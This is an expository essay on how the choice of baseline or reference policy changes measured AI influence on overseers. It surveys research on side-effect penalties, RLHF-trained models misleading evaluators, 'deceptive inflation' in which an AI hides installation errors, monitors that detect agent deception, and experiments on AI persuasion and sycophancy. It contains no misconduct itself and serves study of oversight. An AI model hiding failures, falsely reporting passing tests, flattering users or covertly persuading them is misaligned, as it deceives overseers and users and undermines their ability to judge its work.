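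One remedy is to count each action's later effects at the time the AI takes it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact immediately afterwards, and by the time it falls off and breaks, it would have broken even if the AI had just stood by. They therefore compare two predicted futures, one in which the AI takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it skips the action and does nothing. In the example of the overseer, this method would count the extra point of approval that each week's summaries cause in later weeks. Adding up these effects over 15 weeks would recover the missing 15 points, as long as the predictions were accurate and looked far enough ahead.

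This still gives an AI no reason to put things right. In an example from the later paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an AI opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise mode penalises the AI for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. The initial mode compares the outcome with staying at home, where the vase would be intact, so closing the door reduces the penalty. Similarly, an AI that has wrongly told an overseer that all the tests passed would gain nothing in the stepwise mode by correcting itself. In the initial mode, it would gain if the correction brought the overseer back to the default decision.

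The initial mode has the opposite fault, because it can encourage an AI to undo good work. In a simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, an AI got a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Under several of the penalties they tried, the AI collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken if the AI had done nothing. An AI whose job is to warn reviewers about security flaws might likewise issue a warning, collect its reward, and then reassure the reviewer until approval returned to its default level.

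Lindner and colleagues argue that the AI should reverse side effects of the steps it took to complete the task, such as an open door, but not the task's intended results, such as a saved vase. They conclude that existing baselines either allow both kinds of reversal or prevent both, and that researchers need a new one. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, see some promise in a compromise that replaces the AI's policy over a limited period. The AI would then have a reason to close the door it had just opened, but not to reverse changes from long ago that people have come to rely on.

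This problem concerns the incentives a penalty creates, so an auditor who only wants to measure influence doesn't need to solve it. The auditor can report both figures, 10 points for today's message and 25 for the AI's conduct since deployment.

### Preferences that would have changed anyway

Overseers' standards may change after deployment for reasons unrelated to the AI, so the comparison should be with how they would have judged under the default policy, not with how they judged on the first day. Suppose a security scandal elsewhere would have made reviewers stricter, lowering approval after a test report from 0.70 to 0.60, but the AI's persuasive summaries keep it at 0.70. Approval hasn't changed since the first day, but it is 10 percentage points higher than it would have been under the default policy, and that difference is the AI's influence.

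Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared these baselines for recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on sites such as YouTube. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they wanted to detect when a recommender changes people's preferences in unwanted ways. One baseline was the users' initial preferences. Another was the preferences the same users would develop if the system showed them items at random. They used random items to approximate having no recommender, because a recommender has to show something.

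They tested the idea on simulated users and scored the items each user chose in three ways: by the user's current preferences, by the initial preferences, and by those the user would have had with random recommendations. Higher scores mean that the items suit those preferences better:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
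| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender suited its users best, but only because it had changed what they liked. Under their initial preferences, the items would have scored slightly below zero. The measured shift is the gap between the items' score under the users' changed preferences and their score under either the initial preferences or those of users shown random items. For this recommender, the gap is 7.57 with the first comparison and 8.58 with the second. The second gap is probably larger because users who saw random items drifted in the opposite direction, so the recommender also counteracted that drift. For the recommender that maximised immediate engagement, the choice of comparison hardly matters (3.72 and 3.70).

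These users followed a mathematical model, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which changing people's preferences would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows that the two baselines can differ, but it doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people.

In training, the choice between these baselines can have worse consequences than a misleading number. An AI penalized for any departure from the initial state has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues found this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where two of the three penalties they tried led an AI to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. An AI penalized for any change in its overseers' standards might try to stop them from learning.

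Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, later gave a general definition of influence that compares whole policies from the start. They write that anyone who claims an AI influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" They compare the AI's policy with always doing nothing. The policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible sequences of preferences, from the first step to the last, relative to that baseline. A slow change therefore counts, even if each message makes little difference. The definition identifies whether there is influence, but not how much, and it assumes that there is such a thing as doing nothing. One could instead use another default policy, such as following the road or sending a test report.

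An AI that must satisfy the preferences people would have had without it can still have a reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, but he would never become one without encouragement and would hate it if he did. Without the AI, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so an AI that serves that preference encourages him to become one. He ends up with different preferences and a life he dislikes.

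## A reference assistant as the comparison

An auditor can ask what an overseer would do with a different assistant, rather than without the AI or with the AI behaving as usual. This reference assistant may be real, like last year's version of the same system, or imaginary, like a perfectly honest one.

In the running example, the reference assistant sends a list of flaws, and the AI's summary raises approval by 50 percentage points relative to that list. Other reference assistants would give other figures. Suppose that the AI's summaries tend to leave out failed tests, and that four other assistants would lead to these approval rates:

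| Reference assistant | Approval | Influence of the AI's summary | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: the same summary, but with any failed tests included | 0.62 | +18 | How many approvals depend on the omissions? |
| Neutral: the same facts as the summary, without the praise | 0.72 | +8 | How much does the praise add? |
| Earlier: the previous version of the AI | 0.77 | +3 | What did the latest update change? |
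| Best for the human: whatever leads to the best decisions | 0.60 | +20 | How far are the decisions from the best possible ones? |

The honest assistant must resemble the AI in everything except honesty if the comparison is to measure the effect of dishonesty. The list of flaws doesn't meet this requirement. The honest assistant can be hypothetical, like the careful person in negligence law.

A comparison with the assistant that is best for the human should measure approval of sound and defective changes separately, as well as overall. That assistant leads the overseer to approve exactly the sound changes, which are 60% of the total, so its approval rate is 0.60. Suppose that with the AI's summary the overseer approves 90% of the sound changes and 65% of the defective ones, or 80% overall. Relative to the best assistant, the summary lowers approval of sound changes by 10 points and raises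 approval of defective ones by 65. The overall rate rises by only 20 points, which understates the damage because the two errors partly offset each other.

### Influence that both assistants share

Any influence that the AI and the reference assistant have in common disappears from the comparison. Relative to silence, the summary raises approval by 30 points and the previous version's message raises it by 27. Comparing the two versions leaves only the difference:

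(0.80 − 0.50) − (0.77 − 0.50) = 0.03

If both versions flatter the overseer to the same effect, the 3 points include none of that effect. Comparing against the neutral assistant also doesn't reveal the missing test results, because that assistant leaves them out too.

Comparing each new version only with the previous one misses gradual change, as the stepwise mode does. If approval is 0.50 with the first version, the same as with silence, and each of ten updates adds 3 points, approval rises to 0.80. A company that blocks an update only if it adds more than 5 points will let all ten pass.

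*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the earlier model as the baseline. In the usual form of RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

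In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. The researchers didn't tell the evaluators which version of the model had produced the work.

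After the training, evaluators accepted many more wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only the problems both versions got wrong, so they don't depend on how often each version was right. Across all problems, approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved.

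The increases of 18 to 24 points measure only what the training changed. Measuring the whole influence of the models' arguments would require a group of evaluators who saw no argument. In the question task, both versions invented evidence, though evaluators found the trained model's inventions more convincing, and the earlier model's were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. If the earlier model's inventions led evaluators to accept wrong answers, those errors are already in the "before" column, so the comparison doesn't count them as influence.

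Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models misled evaluators far less often when their own answers were wrong. Using them as the reference helps separate the effect of an imperfect reward from the effect of further training in general.

### A dispute about what the training changed

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that serious faults in the training could explain much of the result. In the question task, the software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

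Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both programs the full passages and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, they didn't see the reward rise while accuracy fell, as they had with the original set-up. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain models in the other two settings. In the programming task, the software cut only about a third of the problems, and they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

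*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check it.

The human evaluators did have the passages, and they accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the earlier ones. The difference is therefore real, but its cause is in doubt, because the training rewarded the models for being convincing and also withheld the text they needed to answer correctly. A company whose models can read the whole text would need to know the effect of training on human feedback alone, which a comparison with the earlier model can't separate from the effect of the missing text.

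### The best policy as the reference

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies mathematically what happens when human evaluators see only part of what an AI has done. It uses the policy that is truly best for the human as its reference.

Let s be everything that happens while the AI does a task, and let the return G(s) measure how good it is for the human. The human sees only some of it, such as a log file, and forms beliefs about the rest. G_obs(s) is the return that the human expects on the basis of those beliefs. The human's error can go in either direction:

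overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging over everything that might happen under a policy π gives its true return J(π), its apparent return J_obs(π), its average overestimation E⁺(π) and its average underestimation E⁻(π). Lang and colleagues then define two faults relative to a reference policy ρ:

- π shows *deceptive inflation* if E⁺(π) > E⁺(ρ) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(ρ).
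- π shows *overjustification* if E⁻(π) < E⁻(ρ) and J(π) < J(ρ).

An AI that inflates makes the human overestimate its work more, and looks better as a result. An AI that overjustifies corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but does worse work. Lang and colleagues compare overjustifying to a doctoral student spending an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The advisor is better informed but would have preferred a shorter account.

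In one of their examples, an AI installs software. Installing a driver is worth 1. The AI can then try to install a package that needs the driver, for another 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. It can also suppress the error message, but a hidden failure counts as −6 because the human would rather know.

After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the driver, just as it would if the AI had stopped there. Suppose that the package installs successfully half the time, and that a human who sees such a log thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped and that it hid a failure. The human then values the result at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2. The policies compare as follows:

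| Policy | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try the package, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the package, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The best policy is to show errors, but hiding them looks best to the human, who values a visible failure at −4 and a hidden one at −2. Hiding errors is therefore deceptive inflation relative to the best policy. It stops looking best only when the human is more than five-sixths sure that a log showing no errors conceals a failure.

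The human's suspicion can also make the AI learn the wrong behaviour. Suppose that the package installs successfully only one time in ten, so the AI should stop after the driver, but the human is 90% sure that the AI is hiding a failure when the log mentions only the driver. Stopping has a true return of 1 and an apparent return of −4.4. Trying the package and showing any errors has a true and apparent return of −2.5. In this example of overjustification, an AI trained on the human's judgements will learn to attempt an installation that usually fails, because the error message shows that the AI isn't hiding anything.

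### Why one of the two faults must appear

Lang and colleagues prove that training on such judgements leads to at least one of these faults whenever it fails to produce a truly best policy. The proof has several conditions:

- What happened completely determines what the human sees.
- The human compares pairs of outcomes, and the probability of preferring one depends, by a fixed formula, on how much better the human expects it to be.
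- The training has unlimited comparisons to learn from, but wrongly assumes that the human sees everything.

Training then favours the policy with the highest apparent return. If that policy is not truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly best policy with a lower apparent return.

The main step is short. For any policy, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent return minus true return:

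E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

If π looks better than ρ but is truly worse, the right-hand side is larger for π than for ρ. The left-hand side must be larger too, which we can rearrange as

[E⁺(π) − E⁺(ρ)] + [E⁻(ρ) − E⁻(π)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive. If human evaluators overestimate π more than they overestimate ρ, then π shows deceptive inflation, since it also looks better than ρ. If they underestimate π less than they underestimate ρ, then π shows overjustification, since it is also actually worse than ρ.

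### Changing the reference

A policy can be deceptive relative to one reference but not another. Take a policy with an average overestimation of 2 and an apparent return of 8. It shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference with an overestimation of 1 and an apparent return of 7, because both of its figures are higher. It doesn't show deceptive inflation relative to a reference with an overestimation of 3 and an apparent return of 4, because the human overestimates the policy's return less than the reference's.

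If the human never underestimates any of these policies, their true returns are 6 for the AI's policy, 6 for the reference that reveals inflation, and 1 for the reference that doesn't. An auditor could therefore clear an AI of deceptive inflation by comparing it with an assistant that does the job badly and covers it up.

In the interview with Filan, Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered a more general definition that let readers choose any reference policy. The best policy might inform people about difficult matters in ways that no trained AI could realistically learn, so an AI that fell short of it might count as deceptive. Under the general definition, readers could instead have compared the AI with a helpful policy that was less skilled at teaching. But the researchers found that changing the reference could change the definition's meaning a great deal, and they worried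 that people would choose a bad reference by accident. Emmons still thought that other sensible references could be useful.

Filan asked whether the theorem would still hold after such a change. Emmons believed that it would fail for an arbitrary reference, though he wanted to check. The software example, with the package installing half the time, supports his view. Suppose the reference is an assistant that skips installing the driver, so that the package always fails, and then hides the error. If the human is equally unsure what an empty log means, this assistant has a true return of −6, an apparent return of −3 and an overestimation of 3. The policy that installs the driver and hides later errors has an overestimation of only 1.5, so it doesn't inflate relative to this assistant. It doesn't overjustify either, since the human underestimates neither of them.

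Lang and colleagues' proof works for any reference policy that is actually better than the AI's policy but looks worse, even if it isn't the best one. An auditor who can find a real assistant with those two properties doesn't need to work out what a perfect one would do.

Even the best possible policy can mislead people. Lang and colleagues give an abstract case, which we can illustrate with a repair. An excellent repair is worth 10 and an adequate one is worth 6, but the customer can't tell them apart. Attempts at an excellent repair usually fail, and the customer can see when they do, so the best policy is to do an adequate repair every time. A customer who thinks the two results equally likely will value the repair at 8, an overestimate of 2. But because this policy is itself the reference, it can't count as deceptive inflation.

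### What a later study changes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, replace the two kinds of error with one figure, Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π). If π_obs is a policy that looks best but isn't, and π* is truly best, then

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs)

A worse policy can look best only if the evaluation favours it by enough to offset its loss in true return. In the software example, the evaluation favours the policy of hiding errors by 1.5, while the loss in true return is 0.5.

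The reference is still the true optimum, but the single figure no longer distinguishes inflation from overjustification. With the suspicious human, the risky installation scores 5.4 points higher than stopping in the evaluation. The human judges the installation with perfect accuracy, so the whole advantage comes from the human undervaluing the AI that stops.

The study's bigger change is in how it detects deception. A second AI, called the monitor, reads the full record of what the first one did and reports any deception it finds. A verifier checks the report, and the first AI loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The method needs no reference policy to classify a particular act as deceptive. The reference matters only for the size of the penalty, which must exceed the advantage that evaluation errors give a deceptive policy over an honest policy that is truly best. In role-playing tests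 with small language models, the method did 26.0% better at reducing deception than the strongest alternative.

### Reference sets in definitions of intention

Emmons told Filan that the definitions of inflation and overjustification deliberately leave out what goes on inside the AI. An AI can learn by trial and error to mislead people without a model of what they believe. Whether it intends to influence them is a separate question, but formal definitions of intention also need alternatives for comparison.

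*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes, roughly, that a person intends an outcome of an act if they would not have performed the act had it made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the person would have done instead, we need a set of other acts, called the reference set. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) explains that this set may contain all the available acts, a smaller selection or just one.

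Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this idea. In their simplest version, an agent intended an outcome if another act would have been just as good for the agent, had that act been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be just as good, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

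An agent may have several reasons for an act, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together, provided that no smaller set would be enough. They also say their account corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which implies that agents can intend outcomes they don't believe they can influence.

Whether an AI counts as having intended to win approval can depend on the reference set. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for each approval and 0 otherwise, and it sends the persuasive summary. If the reference set contains only the test report, the expected rewards are 0.80 for the summary and 0.70 for the report. The report would be just as good if it were guaranteed the same approvals as the summary, so the AI intended to win approval. If the reference set instead contains only a second, equally persuasive summary,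 that summary is just as good without any guarantee. Approval then plays no part in the AI's choice, so by this test the AI didn't intend to win it. This is a reasonable account of why the AI sent one summary rather than the other, but it doesn't explain well why the AI sent a persuasive summary at all.

An AI can also influence its overseers without this kind of intention. If its reward depended only on the length of its messages, its summary would still raise approval by 30 points relative to silence. But silence would earn the AI less reward than the summary even if the same approvals were guaranteed to follow, so the AI would not have intended those approvals.

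Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blame for a bad outcome. Relative to an alternative act a′, the blame for act a is

max(0, P(bad | do(a)) − P(bad | do(a′))) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

The probabilities are the agent's own estimates before acting, c is the cost of an act, and a larger N gives cost less weight. For each alternative, the formula starts from how much more likely the act made the bad outcome, then reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost more. The overall degree of blame is the highest value across the alternatives.

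Suppose the code is defective, so approval is the bad outcome, and the AI's estimates match the probabilities in the original example. Let N be 10, and suppose the list of flaws takes 5 more units of effort to prepare than the summary, while silence and the test report take no more than the summary. The blame for sending the summary is then 0.30 relative to silence, 0.10 relative to the test report, and 0.50 × 5/10 = 0.25 relative to the list of flaws. The overall blame is the largest of these, 0.30.

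An auditor who takes the highest figure doesn't have to choose a single reference, but still has to exclude spurious ones. For example, including a garbled file that every overseer rejects would raise the overall degree of blame to 0.80 if the file were no more burdensome to send than the summary.

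## Experiments that change the comparison group

Most experiments on an AI's influence have one comparison group, so readers can't see how much the result depends on that group. A few recent experiments have three to five groups, and anyone can recompute their results with each group as the comparison.

Hardly any of the participants were overseers. They were shoppers, quiz takers, and people discussing a policy or a personal problem, who weren't asked to approve an AI's work and couldn't escalate a decision to a colleague. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were closer to overseers because they had to accept or reject a model's answers. A trained code reviewer who sees the same assistant every day may react much more or much less strongly than a shopper, so these effect sizes don't carry over to overseers. But a comparison group can hide or exaggerate an effect among overseers in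 the same ways, because those come from the design of the experiment.

### Quiz takers with and without a persuader

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared an AI persuader with both a human persuader and no persuader. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. In total, 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with a person who earned money by persuading them, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer to each question, chosen at random. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

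The share of correct answers came out as follows:

| Quiz takers' partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Nobody | 70.2% (no argument) | 70.2% (no argument) |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, it lowered participants' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points compared with working alone, 7.3 points compared with a human arguing for the wrong answer, and 27.3 points compared with Claude arguing for the right answer. A company deciding whether to replace its salespeople with an AI needs the 7.3-point figure. The 15.1-point figure is more useful to a quiz organiser deciding whether to allow chat at all.

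The paper's main measure is compliance, the share of answers that match what the persuader argued for. Compliance with wrong arguments was 45.7% for Claude persuaders and 35.4% for human persuaders. But people working alone got 29.8% of the answers wrong, so only about 16 of Claude's 45.7 points can count as influence.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders in compliance also shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to around 4 by the tenth. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Resisting a human persuader in this way had no significant effect on later compliance. An experiment that shows each reviewer a single AI message may therefore overstate how much a misleading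 assistant would influence reviewers who work with it for months.

A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, as the persuader. It had a group working alone but no human persuaders, so the researchers used the human results from the first experiment and compared only the question types that both quizzes included. Compliance with wrong arguments was 34.7% for DeepSeek and 28.2% for human persuaders. Participants weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, so differences between the two sets of participants could explain some of that gap.

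DeepSeek's wrong arguments lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, from 75.3% in the follow-up's own solo group to 57.8%. This is a larger drop than Claude's 15.1 points, but the two baselines, both called "working alone", used different quizzes. The follow-up had replaced questions about forecasting with questions about finance and conspiracy theories.

### Sponsored books and the 20% line

Experimenters can sometimes work out what would happen without the AI instead of recruiting a comparison group. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The software secretly picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored. Because the selection was random, readers would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time if promotion had no effect, whatever their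 tastes.

Some readers used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot. In one version, the chatbot only placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. In another, it tried to persuade readers to choose them. A third version did the same but added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and a fourth told the chatbot to hide what it was doing. The differences below are in percentage points:

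| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Against 20% | Against search placement | Against chat placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | +2.4 | | −4.4 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | +6.8 | +4.4 | |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | +41.2 | +38.8 | +34.4 |
| Chat persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | +35.5 | +33.1 | +28.7 |
| Hidden chat persuasion | 40.7% | +20.7 | +18.3 | +13.8 |

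The choice of baseline hardly matters for open persuasion, since the effect is at least 34 points against any of the three. But it determines whether chat placement has a significant effect. The 26.8% for chat placement is significantly above the 20% line but not significantly above search placement, which is itself not significantly above 20%.

Hidden persuasion shows how a comparison between two versions of an AI can mislead. Telling the chatbot to be subtle reduced the share of readers choosing sponsored books by 20.5 percentage points, or a third, compared with open persuasion. A shop could advertise this as a safety improvement, even though hidden persuasion still led 18 more readers in every hundred to choose sponsored books than search placement did, and was harder to spot than open persuasion. Salvi and colleagues measured detection as the share of books a reader named as promoted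 that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing. The average was 17.9% under open persuasion and 9.5% under hidden.

The label gives a similar result. Its 5.7-point reduction compared with unlabelled persuasion was not statistically significant. That figure measures the effect of the label. The chatbot's influence on readers who saw the label was still 33 points relative to search placement.

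A company could test its overseers using the same kind of random choice as the one used for the sponsored books. Suppose a reviewer has to choose one of five acceptable fixes for a bug, and the company picks at random which one the AI recommends. If the recommendation has no influence, reviewers will choose the recommended fix 20% of the time. Any excess over 20% is the AI's influence, and the company doesn't need a separate group that gets no recommendation.

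### Assistants that agree by default

When an experiment compares an altered AI with the ordinary version, the ordinary version may already have the fault the experimenter is looking for. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter users, is a common example.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. After each of the first two guesses, a chatbot gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

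The five versions of the chatbot chose these sequences differently. If someone guessed "increases by two", the confirming version might give 8-10-12, which fits the guess, while the disconfirming version might give 2-8-14, which doesn't. The random version took sequences of even numbers from a fixed list, regardless of the guess. The agreeable version had instructions to make users feel clever, and the default version, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had no instructions about choosing sequences.

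| Chatbot | Found the rule | The default's result, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 5.9% | |
| Confirming | 8.4% | 2.5 points lower |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | 5.9 points lower |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | 8.2 points lower |
| Random | 29.5% | 23.6 points lower |

Compared with the confirming chatbot, the default looks harmless, and the two were statistically equivalent in a further test. Compared with the random chatbot, it seems to have prevented about four in five discoveries. The difference between the default and disconfirming chatbots is less certain. It was significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had chosen in advance because they expected the default to do worse.

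Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the default helps or harms people compared with working alone. In Wason's original puzzle, people made up their own sequences to test, and most chose ones that fitted their guess about the rule. Someone working alone might therefore see much the same examples as someone with the default chatbot, and find the rule about as rarely.

The results for confidence depend even more on the baseline. Between the first round and the last, average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming one. It fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. Relative to the random chatbot, the default raised confidence by 62 points, but relative to where its own users started, it raised confidence by only 5. Nearly all of the larger figure comes from random examples showing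 people that their guesses were wrong. (It is also less secure, because 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.)

Batista and Griffiths explain mathematically why confirming examples teach people nothing. Suppose that after seeing some initial data d₀, a person adopts guess h* with probability p(h*|d₀), and the assistant then draws an example d from the ones that h* predicts. Over many people, the probability of the example is

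Σ p(d|h*) p(h*|d₀)

where the sum runs over all the possible guesses. This is also the denominator that Bayes' rule uses to update the person's beliefs. The two cancel, so the average probability that people give to each guess is the same after the example as before it. Each individual, however, keeps receiving examples that fit their own guess and grows more certain of it. An auditor who only counted how many people held each belief before and after would conclude that the assistant had no influence, although it had made everyone surer of whatever they already thought.

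The default assistant caused a different problem in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Naveed and Fain (2026), because it was more sycophantic than a version told to be objective. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. In one test, the default version agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time, about halfway between the objective version's 54.8% and the strongly sycophantic version's 89.5%. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version on 8.7%.

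Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of these versions and rated it on five-point scales. After statistical adjustment, the strongly sycophantic version scored 0.81 points higher for respect than the objective one, and the default scored 0.78 points higher than the objective one. The strongly sycophantic version therefore beat the default by only about 0.03. A company that tested whether flattery wins approval by adding flattery to its default assistant would conclude that it doesn't, but if it removed flattery instead, it would conclude that it does.

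Some of the study's other results depend much less on the comparison. People changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they talked to. But the study had no group without an AI, so the discussions may not have caused these changes. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, 3.6% with the default, 7.0% with the mildly sycophantic version and 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic one. The objective version is about 10 percentage points above the default but only about 4 above the strongly sycophantic version. The difference between the objective and default versions was significant in a pairwise test, but the overall test for differences among the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of outcomes.

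### What "neutral" means

If the default assistant is already sycophantic, an experimenter may want to build a neutral one for comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did so for a three-week study of 1,364 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Participants discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no AI. Leaving out the instruction to flatter was not enough to make an assistant neutral, so the researchers added a step that removed flattering and approving language from its answers.

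The researchers chose the neutral assistant as their main baseline because a comparison with a challenging one could not separate two effects. If people feel more certain of their views after talking to a sycophantic assistant than after talking to a challenging one, the sycophancy may have raised their certainty or the challenges may have lowered it. In the study, people in the sycophantic group felt more certain than those in the challenging group, but not significantly more than those in the neutral group. This fits better with the challenges having lowered certainty.

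Other effects did appear in the comparison with the neutral assistant. People in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

The group without an AI filled in only the first and last surveys. It can serve as a baseline for traits that both surveys measured, such as intellectual humility, but not for how people felt after each conversation, because its members had no conversations with an AI. Similarly, a group of overseers with no assistant would provide a baseline for how often reviewers approve changes, but not for how much they trust the assistant's messages.

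Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) used "neutral" differently in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their neutral agent tried to benefit the user. They compared it with two manipulative agents, one that had only a hidden aim and another that also had a list of psychological tactics. In each of several imaginary situations, the 233 participants rated four options, one best and three harmful, before and after talking to an agent.

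In emotional situations, such as handling a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral agent, 42.3% with the agent that had a hidden aim and 41.5% with the one that also had tactics. The hidden aim therefore added 29.5 points relative to the neutral agent, but an experiment with only the two manipulative agents would have found a difference of just 0.8 points. For financial decisions, the paper's abstract gives an increase of 26.5 points for the agent with a hidden aim, while its results section gives 33.1.

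People also switched to the *best* option more often with the neutral agent, in 28.2% of emotional cases compared with 11.7% for the agent with a hidden aim. The neutral agent gave good advice, so part of this gap may be the benefit of that advice rather than the effect of manipulation. Only a comparison with a group that had no agent could separate the two.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked fifty-three people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings. A control chatbot talked only about non-moral matters.

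Among people who received arguments in both directions, the persuasive chatbot moved their average rating from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency, and from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness. The average for the control conversations stayed at 5.4. Comparing against the control conversations accounts for the passage of time and the experience of chatting with an AI. It doesn't show what a balanced conversation about the same acts would have done, and thinking an act through might itself change how people rate it.

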